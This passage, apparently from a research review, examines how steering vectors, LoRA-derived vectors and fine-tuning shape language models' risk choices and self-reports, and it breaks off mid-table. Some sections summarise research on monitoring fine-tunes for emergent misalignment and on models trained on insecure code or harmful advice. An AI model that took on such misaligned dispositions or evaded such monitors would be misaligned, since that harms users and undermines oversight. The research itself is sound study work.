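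Removing the task-instruction directions from the activations reduced the description-based families' effect on self-reports by 58% to 77%, although the models could still answer the personality questionnaire with little disturbance. In the small example, A's push would show up along B's direction in the later layer, but here the changes caused by steering overlapped with the removed directions at most about twice as much as chance would predict. This suggests a different kind of dependence, in which later layers may need information stored along those directions to convert a push into a different rating, even though the push itself does not pass through them.

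The vector test also showed some overlap among the self-report directions. Risk descriptions kept 72% of their effect when the researchers removed one other family at a time. When they removed all the others together, risk descriptions kept only 7% and personality profiles kept 33%. The other directions together therefore cover most of what the risk descriptions use, although no single one does. This loosely parallels the human data, in which self-reports agree with one another better than behavioural tasks do. A model's self-description may depend on a few shared dimensions that have little influence on its choices.

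### Single decisions in small models

All the results for choices concern one number stated in advance. An agent that plays many rounds and sees its wins and losses, like the slot-machine players in the study by Lee and colleagues, might draw on other parts of the model. The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and self-reports and behaviour might be more closely linked in larger models. The strength of this link varied greatly between models in the earlier prompting experiments.

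The scoring adds some uncertainty. In log-odds, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as a rise from 33% to 50%, although only the second would noticeably change what the model does. This matters less for the own-choice directions, since at the highest strength half of the answers were within two cards or pumps of the minimum or maximum. In the balloon task, models also gave only about 4% of their probability to a bare number, because they usually began their reply in some other way. The score therefore describes a rare kind of reply and may not match the number the model would have given in a full answer.

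In both tasks, the model also chooses how far to go, and neither offers a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, the comparison that defines risk attitude. The tasks resemble each other more than they resemble choices about surgery or travel. If a direction fails to transfer between two such similar games, it is unlikely to work across choices about money, health and travel. But the failure could equally come from details of the games, such as how a prompt lists loss cards, and two tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

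The study did not fine-tune any model. Its own-choice directions hardly changed self-reports, but in *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B on 288 risky or safe choices did change them. Fine-tuning may add a different kind of vector, or Gemma 3 12B may link its choices and self-descriptions more closely than the four models in this study do.

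## What fine-tuning on risky choices adds to activations

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B to pick risky options adds almost the same vector to its activations at every token. When Wang and colleagues replaced the fine-tuning with a single trained vector, the model still described itself as a risk-taker. This result needs explaining, because directions built from a model's own choices barely changed self-reports in the previous section. The main test outside the training data was self-report, so it is also uncertain whether the vector represents risk.

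### Choices without labels

The data come from Betley and colleagues, who first reported that models trained on such choices can describe their own disposition. An interim report that preceded Wang and colleagues' paper describes 288 questions, each with a risky option and a safe one. In one question, the model chooses between posting a meme that is certain to get 100 likes and one that might get 1,000 or none. The model replies with a single letter. The options appear in random order, and neither is labeled as risky or safe. The researchers trained on 80% of the questions and kept the rest for testing. They made a risky model by always using the risky option as the target answer, and a safe model by always using the safe one.

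A risk-neutral agent would choose the risky meme whenever the chance of 1,000 likes is above 10%, because its expected value is then higher. At a chance of 50%, by the formula from the first section, an agent would refuse it only if 0.5 × 1,000^r were less than 100^r, which means an r below about 0.3. If many of the questions are like this one, the safe model has to become strongly risk-averse, while the risky model could give every target answer by being risk-neutral.

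The team asked the model ten questions about its own disposition, such as how it would rate its appetite for risk from 1 to 10. They left out the usual chat formatting because it may lead a model to reply that it is a language model and has no personality. The score was the difference between the risky and safe answers' logits, the raw numbers that determine each answer's probability. After fine-tuning with a LoRA on all layers, the model chose the trained option on about 97% of the held-out questions, and its self-reports moved in the same direction.

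### From a fine-tune to a vector

A fine-tune that changes every layer is hard to analyse because each change alters the input to later layers. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained LoRAs on one layer at a time, modifying only the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. A LoRA on a single layer between about 20 and 30, out of 48, changed self-reports as much as a LoRA on every layer, and layer 22 worked best.

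They then extracted a vector from the LoRA:

1. Run a text through the layer with and without the LoRA, and subtract the MLP's original output from its tuned output. This gives one difference vector per token.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of difference vectors.
3. If nearly all of them lie along one line, scale each to length 1 and average them.
4. Give the average the typical length of the differences along that line, and add it to the original model.

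The comparison used the last 20 tokens of a training question and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet before Trafalgar. Almost all 780 pairs of the 40 difference vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1. The LoRA therefore makes nearly the same kind of change whether or not the text involves a choice.

Wang and colleagues took the absolute values of the cosines, so an added vector that pointed one way on half the tokens and the opposite way on the rest would have given values near 1, just as a constant vector would. The interim report largely rules out such a reversal for the safe model. On about 90 tokens of a passage about poetry, all the cosines were close to +1, except those involving the first token.

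Cosines also don't measure length. Even a rank-one LoRA, which always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, can add three times as much of it on one token as on another. Wang and colleagues say they looked only at the last 20 tokens because the differences sometimes spike in length on very early ones.

Gemma normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so even a constant vector added to that output would shift the residual stream by different amounts on different tokens. The vector makes up a larger share of the normalised output on tokens where the rest of the MLP's output is small. Comparisons with directions from the residual stream, such as those in the earlier sections, should therefore use the shift measured after normalisation.

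### Adding the vector back

The last step tests whether the shared vector affects the model's behavior. In the interim report, the researchers added the layer-22 vector to the original model at one layer at a time, and it affected choices and self-reports at roughly the same layers. They reported the largest effect across a range of strengths, which makes the effect at every layer look larger, and they do not mention a comparison with random vectors.

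The paper gives results for extracted vectors only on a different task, in which a model learns a numerical function, such as 3x + 2, from examples that refer to it by a code name, and must then describe the function. The extracted vectors had the same kind of effect as the LoRA, but weaker and less consistent. Either the averaging lost something, or the LoRA does more than add a constant vector.

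Other researchers have extended the extraction to fine-tunes that change many layers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages the difference between the tuned and original models' activations over all the tokens of many prompts. *First-Order Steering* (2026) calculates how fast a layer's activations change as the strength of a LoRA moves away from zero, and averages that rate over many inputs.

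### Caution, or just less?

Wang and colleagues interpreted the safe model's vector by comparing it with the output vector of every token in Gemma's vocabulary. The ten best matches included "cautious" and "cautions". Six others were words in several languages meaning "less", "lowering" or "reduction", and the remaining two were "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if" or "when". In the interim report, the tokens at the opposite end included "thrilling" and "exhilarating", but also "overflowing" and the German word for "higher".

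The matches are weak, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.08. A random vector's cosines with the roughly 262,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would have a standard deviation of 0.016, so its best match would also be around 0.07. The evidence is therefore the meaning of the matched words, since a random vector's best matches would not mostly concern reduction and caution. Wang and colleagues judged the top tokens by hand for layers 20 to 29 and found related words at many of those layers.

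As with the card and balloon tasks in the previous section, the words for "less" could reflect a push towards smaller amounts rather than caution. A gamble usually offers a larger prize than the sure option, so such a push would look like caution. It would also lower a self-rating from 1 to 10. But people often describe caution as reducing something, and "thrilling" has little to do with quantity. Questions without amounts, such as a choice between a familiar route and an untried one, would help to separate the two explanations.

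### A vector trained from scratch

Wang and colleagues also trained vectors without a LoRA. They started with a random vector of length 1, added it to one layer's MLP output at the last token before the answer, and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave the target answers. At the best layers, these vectors changed self-reports at least as much as the LoRAs did. According to the interim report, a vector trained at layer 22 also chose the right option on held-out questions more often than the LoRA at that layer.

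This is stronger evidence for an existing concept than the near-identical differences are. The risky option is A about as often as B, so a vector that favoured one letter would be right about half the time. To be right almost every time, a fixed vector has to influence a comparison that the original model already makes between the two options. That comparison might be between amounts rather than levels of risk, but training the vector could not have created it, because the model's weights did not change. In a variant of the task, a fixed vector made the model take risks only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, perhaps by changing which earlier tokens the last token draws on.

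### Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5

For the safe model, the interim report gives a cosine of 0.5 between the extracted and trained vectors. That is about 31 standard deviations above chance in 3,840 dimensions, so the two clearly overlap, but only 25% of either vector's squared length lies along the other. They should be nearly identical if training always found the one direction that represents risk.

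The researchers suggest that many different directions may steer the model towards safety. The random starting vector could be a simpler explanation. Suppose this vector has length 1 and stays in place while training adds a useful part of length L that points exactly along the extracted vector. The two parts are almost perpendicular, so the trained vector's cosine with the extracted one is about L/√(L² + 1). This is 0.5 if L is 0.58, but 0.98 if L is 5. Wang and colleagues do not report the final lengths. Subtracting the starting vector from the trained one before taking the cosine would show how much of the mismatch it causes.

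On the function-learning task, Wang and colleagues trained five vectors for the same function from different random starts, and these had low cosines with one another. The trained vectors also had very low cosines with an obvious candidate, the activation for the real function's name minus the activation for its code name. Steering with this candidate still worked well at early layers.

Vectors can therefore have similar effects without pointing in similar directions. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives another example. On a general instruction-following task, steering directions from a probe-like method had average absolute cosines of only 0.01 to 0.03 with directions from rank-one LoRAs, yet the two methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks.

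One could test the shared-direction hypothesis by splitting the trained vector into the part along the extracted vector and the perpendicular remainder, then steering with each separately. If only the part along the extracted vector changed choices, the remainder would be noise. If both parts changed choices, the model would have at least two directions that influence them, and the result of a single training run would depend partly on its starting point.

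### Why self-reports change

Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may change self-reports by strengthening a link between choices and self-reports that is weak in the original model. The trained vectors are evidence against this explanation, at least for Gemma 3 12B. Adding a vector doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever makes the vector produce both a risky choice and a risky self-description must already exist in the original model.

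A likelier reason is the variety of the training questions, though neither study tested this. Kocielnik and colleagues built each own-choice direction from a single game, so it could represent something specific to that game, such as how favourable a board was. Wang and colleagues' questions span many invented scenarios, and one about memes has little in common with one about money except that one option is uncertain. A single vector must work for all of them, which rules out most features specific to one setting. The remaining features may be general enough to affect the model's answer to a question about its attitude to risk.

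The two studies also used different models and questionnaires. Wang and colleagues optimised their vectors to change answers, while Kocielnik and colleagues mostly took average differences. Researchers could isolate the effect of variety by training one vector on a few hundred choices from a single card game and another on the varied questions, then comparing how far each moves self-reports. If the proposed explanation is right, the card-game vector should move them much less.

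Wang and colleagues' vector affects both choices and self-reports, but it could be a sum of two directions rather than a representation of one concept. Kocielnik and colleagues also steered with weighted sums of two nearly perpendicular directions, one that moves choices and one that moves self-reports. When both parts pointed towards risk, or both away from it, choices and self-reports moved together in 91% of cases. However, Wang and colleagues rewarded only choices, so the part that moves self-reports would have had to appear as a by-product.

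Some of the effect may not depend on the model's view of itself. According to the interim report, fine-tuning had much the same effect when the questions left out the word "you" and asked about risk in general. A vector that makes words such as "cautious" more likely might change any answer about risk, including one about the model. A choice in a new domain, with no words for risk in the answers, would better test whether the disposition generalises.

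### Traces of narrow training

The constant vector may be partly a product of the uniform training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of their data sets consisted of risky financial advice, though they did not use Wang and colleagues' choices. They ran each original and fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

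For Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on the financial advice, the words closest to this average shift included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added a multiple of the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model recommended tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

This shift reflects the topic of the training data as well as any disposition. The best matches for Wang and colleagues' vector contained no such topic, which fits the idea that training on varied questions mainly adds what the questions have in common. The comparison is loose because one model was trained on written advice and the other on single-letter answers.

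Minder and colleagues tested whether the model uses such a shift by undoing it. If d is the unit vector along the average shift, they replaced each tuned activation with

h_tuned − ((h_tuned − h_original) · d)d

This restores the original model's projection on d and leaves everything else unchanged, so it avoids the overshoot that removing the direction can cause. The comparison uses differences between the original model's activations at pairs of random tokens, which are a stricter control than random vectors.

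Minder and colleagues ran this test on small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had learned false facts from invented documents. In all three, undoing the shift made the model much worse at predicting its fine-tuning data than the control vectors did. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary text, but in Gemma its effect on ordinary text was no larger than that of the controls. They interpret the shift as a form of overfitting, because every training document has the same general subject and a model can therefore reduce its error by applying the same shift everywhere.

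Mixing other data into fine-tuning penalizes a constant shift in activations, and it did shrink the traces. Adding even a tenth as much ordinary web text to the 40,000 fine-tuning documents made the shift much harder to read. With twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, answers steered with the shift were hardly closer to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered answers. Llama 3.2 1B lost its readable trace with the smallest addition, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less.

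All 288 risk questions reward the same disposition, so the training does not penalize a model for adding the same shift to its activations on every input. A model that learned to take risks as one part of a broad training mix might not develop the near-constant vector found in Gemma. Training on the same questions mixed with ordinary text would show whether self-reports still change once the constant shift has shrunk. If they did, the change would not depend on this kind of overfitting.

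### Measuring a shift along a direction built beforehand

The third claim of the shared-direction hypothesis requires the shift from fine-tuning to lie along a direction that governs risk attitude in the original model. A vector extracted from the fine-tune shows only what the training added, so the best test is to find the risk-attitude direction without using the fine-tune.

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, can be used to measure how far fine-tuning moves a model's activations along a trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. The model writes replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite, and the direction is the difference between their average activations. If d is that direction scaled to unit length and h is an activation,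 the shift along the trait is (h_tuned − h_original) · d, averaged over a set of prompts.

The textbook also describes adding a persona vector during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the data without moving along that direction. Researchers could test this for risk by adding an independently built risk vector while training a model on risky choices, then removing the vector. If the model had learned much less risk-taking than after ordinary training, the vector would have substituted for the change that fine-tuning normally makes.

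In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters during fine-tuning, using seven directions built beforehand. The directions represented traits such as honesty, power-seeking and confidence, but not risk attitude. They wanted to detect when fine-tuning had made a model broadly misaligned, meaning that more than 6% of its replies to a standard set of questions were harmful.

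Nghiem and colleagues used a single persona vector for "evil" as a baseline. On fine-tuning data not used to calibrate the monitors, it missed 3.7% of the misaligned checkpoints (saved stages of training) and wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe ones. The seven directions together missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. Activations can therefore move far along one plausible direction without the model showing the behaviour that the direction is named after.

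They also trained models on matched answers to the same questions about extreme sports, one set dangerous and the other benign. For Llama and Qwen, the benign training moved activations 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training. But in each of the four models, at most 0.46% of replies were misaligned after benign training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. A study of risky choices would need a similar control, such as training on questions in the same format with arbitrary answers.

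### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have measured how a model trained on risky or safe choices shifts along an independently built risk direction. The two closest studies each did part of this. Kocielnik and colleagues built a risk direction with Chen and colleagues' method, but used it only to steer models they had not fine-tuned. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) train several traits into models, including a taste for risk, but they train on written answers rather than choices. They compare the resulting activation shifts with one another, not with directions built beforehand.

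*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for a different effect, in which a "student" model picks up a preference from number sequences that a "teacher" model wrote. The student's shift grew more similar to the teacher's vector during training. Training on sequences from a neutral teacher gave a similarity of about 0.1, which is small but well above chance for random vectors in thousands of dimensions. Neutral training is therefore a better baseline for risk than random vectors.

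Lee and colleagues' betting direction, built at layers 16 to 21, and Zhu and colleagues' vectors for gambles both come from Gemma-2-9B. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained the same model on risky choices with a rank-one LoRA at layer 19. Because these pieces already exist, measuring the shift from this training at layer 19 on ordinary text and comparing it with the betting and gamble directions would take little computing power.

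Training one copy on risky choices and another on safe ones would help isolate the effect of risk attitude. If the risky copy shifts by g + v and the safe copy by g − v, where g is what any fine-tuning in this format adds and v is the part specific to risk, then half the difference between the shifts is v and half their sum is g. In practice, the risk-specific parts will not be exact opposites, especially if the questions require strong risk aversion from the safe copy but only risk neutrality from the risky one.

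The result would also help explain the changes in self-reports. If v lay mostly along the betting direction, with little component along a risk persona vector, then training on varied choices would have produced much the same direction that Lee and colleagues found in one game. If v had substantial components along both, that would suggest it is a sum of separate directions. If v had little in common with either but still moved both choices and self-reports, it might be a shared direction that existing methods have missed.

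## How far trained risk attitudes carry across domains

Nearly all experiments that fine-tune models on choices and then test them in other domains train on choices about money. The results suggest that this training changes answers about money more than answers about health, ethics or social life, and that even small changes in format can weaken the effect.

### From gambles to a questionnaire

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on choices between two gambles, each with two possible prizes. They used a utility function to label the preferred gamble in each pair, with some randomness when the two were close in utility. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

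Three of the target functions matter here. Two follow the first section's formula, in which an agent values x dollars at x^r, with r = 6 (strongly risk-seeking) and r = 0.29 (risk-averse). The third is logarithmic, which is the limit as r approaches 0 and slightly more risk-averse than r = 0.29. For an even chance of $100 or $200, which has an expected value of $150, the certainty equivalents are about $179, $144 and $141, respectively.

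After training, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with its target on 90% to 94% of new pairs of gambles. When it chose among four gambles instead of two, agreement fell to between 78% and 79%, where guessing would give 25%.

The test across domains used DOSPERT, the questionnaire about risky activities from the card and balloon experiments. It has six items in each of five domains: financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social. Qwen2.5-7B and its three trained versions rated each activity from 1 to 7 for how likely they were to do it and, separately, for how risky it seemed. They answered each question ten times, so a domain score averages 60 answers. Wang, Li and Chen give these scores only on a radar chart without printed values. They report that the versions differed most on financial risk-taking, where the risk-seeking version scored highest, and much less in the other four domains.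 The risk-seeking version also rated activities as less risky than the others did.

Perceived risk fell, whereas a habit of writing larger numbers would have raised both ratings. The training may therefore have changed how dangerous things seem to the model as well as how willing it is to accept danger.

The uneven pattern is harder to interpret. Three of the six financial items are about betting a day's income, which is close to the training data. The ethical items include keeping a wallet with $200 in it, and a model could become bolder without becoming less honest. Each domain has only six items, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably change its score, and repeating them ten times doesn't fix this. DOSPERT also collects self-reports, which training on choices can change, but they are weak evidence of how the model would choose between two medical treatments.

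Wang, Li and Chen report scores for a second questionnaire, the 13-item Grable and Lytton scale of financial risk tolerance. A score of 23 to 28 counts as average and 33 or more as high.

| Model | Before training | Target r = 6 | Target r = 0.29 | Logarithmic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 30.9 | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 29.6 | 26.7 | 26.0 |
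| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 28.1 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 31.1 | 28.2 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 28.6 | 23.5 | 23.6 |

Risk-seeking training raised the score by 3.6 points on average. The two kinds of risk-averse training lowered it by only 0.4 and 0.9 points, and the score rose in two of the six models trained towards r = 0.29. These results are weak evidence against transfer, because the risk-averse targets may have required very little change. Before any training, the power function that best fitted Qwen2.5-7B's choices had r = 0.34, although it predicted only 75% of them. Training that model towards r = 0.29 would therefore change it very little.

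Even the risk-seeking effect is small compared with what a prompt can do. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer as an aggressive investor raised its score from 22.7 to 44.6, four times the change from training. The training carried over only partly to a different kind of question about money, and we should expect it to carry over less to questions about other topics.

### Larger stakes in the same domain

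Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on low-stakes choices, and it became more cautious about astronomically large gambles. This looks like much more impressive transfer. The rate of choosing the safe option rose from 2.45% to about 65% with supervised fine-tuning, 67% with tie training (which includes questions with several equally good answers) and 46% with DPO. The earlier figure of about 70% for fine-tuning comes from another version of the paper, which gives 52% for DPO. The effect also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, Gemma and Llama.

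The stakes in the training and test gambles differ by up to 98 orders of magnitude, but the model is still choosing from a menu of gambles with stated odds, so this is transfer across stakes rather than domains. The target behaviour also has a property that makes transfer to large stakes easier than it sounds.

The target agent has constant absolute risk aversion, with a utility of −e^(−0.01x) for x dollars. It values an even chance of $100 or nothing the same as a certain $38, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent. When the prize is enormous, the utility of winning is practically zero, so the certainty equivalent of a gamble with probability p of winning is −100 × ln(1 − p), whatever the size of the prize. That is $69 for a 50% chance and $230 for a 90% chance. The agent's choices at high stakes therefore depend almost entirely on the odds. A model could match the agent on many questions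 by choosing the option most likely to pay, and this rule works as well for trillions as for tens of dollars because it uses only the probabilities.

The supervised training could also have taught a procedure. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the three kinds of training on four newer models, reports that the 1,000 target answers in the supervised training were worked solutions. A model that has learned to write out a calculation can apply it to any menu of options with numbers in it. This would be real generalisation, but it wouldn't require an internal quantity that also governs decisions about health or travel.

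Zhang and colleagues found that the caution partly carried over to gambles over other goods, including GPU-hours (time on AI chips), lives saved and money belonging to a user. These gambles come closer to a change of domain, but the GPU-hours questions are nearly the same text with a different noun and unit, so a rule about odds would carry over to them too.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote new questions in four formats to test the trained models. The questions embedded the choice in a longer task, required the model to act through a software tool, gave the odds only in words, or asked it to divide a budget instead of picking from a menu. On the two Qwen models, the three kinds of training produced the target choice in 46% to 57% of cases, averaged over the four formats. Guessing would give 50% on the first three formats, which have two options each, though an untrained model that maximised expected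 value might do worse. On the budget questions, the trained models often answered in the template from their training and put the whole budget on the gamble, the opposite of what they were trained to do.

On the same questions, Qwen models trained on a written description of a risk-averse character reached 90% and 95%, so the questions were not too hard. The comparison somewhat favors character training, because Dhoot and colleagues picked the best of twelve such models for each size and ran each of the other methods once. On the two Gemma models, training on gambles did at least as well as character training. How much the training depends on format therefore seems to vary a lot between model families, so a result from one family may not hold for others.

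As a side effect, character training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards. This may be because the character description presents modest, reliable pay and being content with enough as good, which could favour taking a smaller reward now. Training on gambles alone would be a cleaner test of whether caution and impatience share a direction.

### How consistent are untrained models?

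Transfer is easy to misjudge if models already treated domains differently, or all alike, before training. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents for nine models without extra training. The gambles always had even odds, but the size of the stakes, the beneficiary and the setting varied.

Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk neutrality from gambles worth $10 to gambles worth $10 million. It has no strong tendency to become cautious as stakes rise, at least in that range, so the high-stakes caution that Zhang and colleagues found in the same model probably came from the training. Larger models would need more care, since Claude Sonnet 5's certainty equivalent was 10% below the expected value at $10 and 24% below it at $10 million. If someone trained it on small gambles and tested it on large ones only after training, some of its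 natural caution would look like transfer.

The setting also mattered for some models. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 realistic scenarios, including a choice of crops, a pension fund and an AI system's computing budget. Most models were close to risk-neutral in most of them, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of making 80 or 10. It chose the 14 and wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake. That answer has little to do with risk, because an agent that sees no benefit in more of a good has no reason to gamble for it. A shift in such an agent's risk attitude might not show in that scenario.

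Consistent behaviour across domains may also have a cause other than a shared direction. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models behave alike across settings because they increasingly calculate the expected value of each option and choose the higher one. They found that older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality in formats that made this calculation easier, such as when the prompt asked for reasoning. If they are right, fine-tuning could replace one procedure with another, and choices would then change together in every domain that states its odds in numbers but much less in domains that don't. This would be hard to distinguish from a shared direction unless the tests include decisions without numbers.

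### What one direction predicts, and what several predict

Suppose fine-tuning moves activations by an amount a along a single direction, and each domain has a sensitivity s, the change in its score per unit of movement. The score in each domain then changes by a × s. Fine-tuning should therefore change the score in every domain where s isn't zero, and the ratios between these changes should be the same whatever the value of a. For a given a, a domain's score changes little only if its sensitivity is low.

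Suppose instead that each domain has its own direction. If these directions were perpendicular and training on money moved activations only along the money direction, activations would not move along the others. But directions for related things usually overlap, and any overlap produces some transfer. For example, if the money direction has a cosine of 0.25 with both the health and social directions, and training moves activations 3 units along the money direction, they also move 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 units along each of the other two.

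With suitable sensitivities, both accounts give the same results:

| Domain | One direction (movement × sensitivity) | Separate directions (movement × sensitivity) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 3 × 0.4 | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Health | 3 × 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Social | 3 × 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.4 | 0.3 |

This is the pattern that Wang, Li and Chen describe, with invented numbers, and it can't support one account over the other. The 7% of the steering effect that carried over between the card and balloon games is just as ambiguous. No single training run can distinguish the two accounts, because any set of changes in the same direction fits the first account if the sensitivities are free to vary.

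Training to several different levels of risk aversion doesn't help distinguish the two accounts either, because doubling the movement doubles every change in the table under both. Such training is feasible, since Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to preset levels in a portfolio task and matched them closely.

Training on a different domain is more useful for telling whether domains share one direction or have separate ones. Suppose training on health choices also moves activations by 3 units. With one direction, the changes are the same as before, so the largest is still for money, even though the training never mentioned it. With separate directions, the change is 1.2 for health and 0.3 for money. An experimenter could train on each domain in turn, test on all of them, and record the results in a grid with one row per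 training domain. If there is one direction, the rows should be proportional to one another. If there are separate directions, the changes should be largest where the training and test domains match.

The rows could be proportional even if money and health had separate directions. If any training on risky choices moved activations 3 units along a money direction and 0.75 along a health direction, the grid would look the same as it would with one direction. Large matching entries would also be compatible with a shared direction, because training can move activations along that direction and also teach habits specific to its own domain.

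The choice of test questions can also distort the grid. Mikaelson and colleagues found that most models switch abruptly, not gradually, from the gamble to the sure amount. Suppose training lowers such a model's certainty equivalent for a gamble from the expected value of $100 to $90. If the test offers only sure amounts of $80 and $110, the model makes the same choices as before and the domain appears unaffected. Measuring the certainty equivalent in every domain before and after training would avoid this. But sensitivities inferred from behaviour could still be adjusted to fit the results, which is the more basic problem. Researchers can measure the sensitivities separately by steering the model along a candidate direction before fine-tuning, and can measure the movement along that direction from the model's activations afterwards.

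## Do different fine-tunes move activations the same way?

When researchers train separate copies of a model on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, the copies' activations move in nearly the same direction. This is the best-studied case of a shared direction across fine-tunes, but it involves harmful advice rather than risk attitude. No published study appears to have made the same comparison between copies trained on risky choices about money, health or time.

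With one copy trained on bets and another on medical choices, researchers could run three tests:

- **Compare the shifts.** Run both copies and the original model on the same texts, and take the cosine between the copies' average activation shifts.
- **Remove one copy's direction from the other.** Subtract the component along the betting shift from the medical copy's activations, and see whether its medical choices become less bold.
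- **Carry a vector into the other domain.** Add the betting shift to the original model, and see whether its medical choices become bolder.

Both copies have to start from the same model, because the axes of activation space differ from one model to another.

The shifts from fine-tuning two copies of a model can have a high cosine even if the copies learned nothing in common about risk. For example, fine-tuning in a certain format might always add the same vector of length 3, while each domain adds its own vector of length 1, with all these vectors perpendicular. The two shifts would then have a dot product of 9 and a length of √10 each, so their cosine would be 0.9. Training a third copy on arbitrary answers in the same format would show which part of the shift comes from the format.

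### Risky choices and insecure code

Bozoukov and colleagues ran versions of all three tests on copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They trained one copy on risky economic decisions and another to write code with security flaws.

They had already found that training very few parameters is enough to change a model's self-reports. In Gemma-2-9B, a rank-one LoRA on a single matrix at layer 19 made the model describe itself as a risk-taker in 100% of test answers, the same as a rank-32 LoRA on every layer. A single steering vector also reached 100%, whether they extracted it from the LoRA or trained it directly. They asked the model, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and how it would rate its risk predisposition from 0 to 100. For insecure code, the rank-one LoRA scored 85% and the larger one 82%. The rank-one LoRA did somewhat worse than the larger one in a game where the model tries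 to make a user say a secret word (66% vs. 72% for one word, and 56% vs. 68% for another).

The comparison between copies uses three vectors from each copy: the LoRA's matrix B, which is a single vector at rank one; the main axis of the LoRA's changes to activations; and a vector trained from scratch. The table gives the cosines.

| Risk vector | Code: matrix B | Code: main axis | Code: trained vector |
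|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix B | 0.02 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Main axis | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Trained vector | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Some of these cosines are much further from zero than random vectors would be likely to give, though Bozoukov and colleagues describe them as near zero. In this model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream, the cosines of random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.014. The cosine of −0.27 is therefore 19 standard deviations from zero, and the cosine of 0.19 is almost 14. All six cosines between vectors of different kinds are at least four standard deviations from zero, while the three between vectors of the same kind are within two.

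Everything a rank-one LoRA adds at its own layer is a multiple of B, so the main axis there should be B itself, possibly with its sign flipped. The four cosines in the top left of the table should therefore be equal in size, but they range from 0.00 to 0.27. Perhaps the vectors came from different layers or training runs, which could lower the cosines even if both copies had learned the same thing. The signs of the cosines also mean little for B and the main axis, because reversing either vector would still describe the same LoRA.

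The removal test subtracted the parts of the risk vectors that lay along the code vectors. Steering with the remainder still made the model describe itself as a risk-taker in 92% to 100% of answers. Removing a component with a cosine of 0.27 leaves 96% of a vector's length, so a small effect is unsurprising. But Kocielnik and colleagues found with quantity cues that a component of about that size can account for most of an effect. Scores this close to 100% could also hide a moderate loss of steering strength.

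In the last test, the model described its code as insecure in 18% to 22% of answers when steered with the risk vectors, and described itself as a risk-taker in 10% or 11% when steered with the code vectors. Bozoukov and colleagues do not give rates for the unsteered model, so these figures might reflect a little transfer or none.

They conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. A simpler explanation is that the vectors represent two different dispositions, since writing code with a memory leak has little in common with preferring a gamble to a sure sum. A large overlap would have been surprising, so the lack of one is little evidence about whether risky choices about money and health share a direction.

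### Harmful advice about money, health and sport

Research on emergent misalignment offers a closer comparison. Its standard training sets include bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports, which roughly match three of the five domains in the DOSPERT questionnaire. Models trained on any one of these sets give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

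In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several such models by averaging differences in activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues also used directions from one model to suppress misalignment in others. So the fine-tunes passed both the comparison test and the removal test.

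Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wider range of training data. They added insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as programming tasks without changing the content.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
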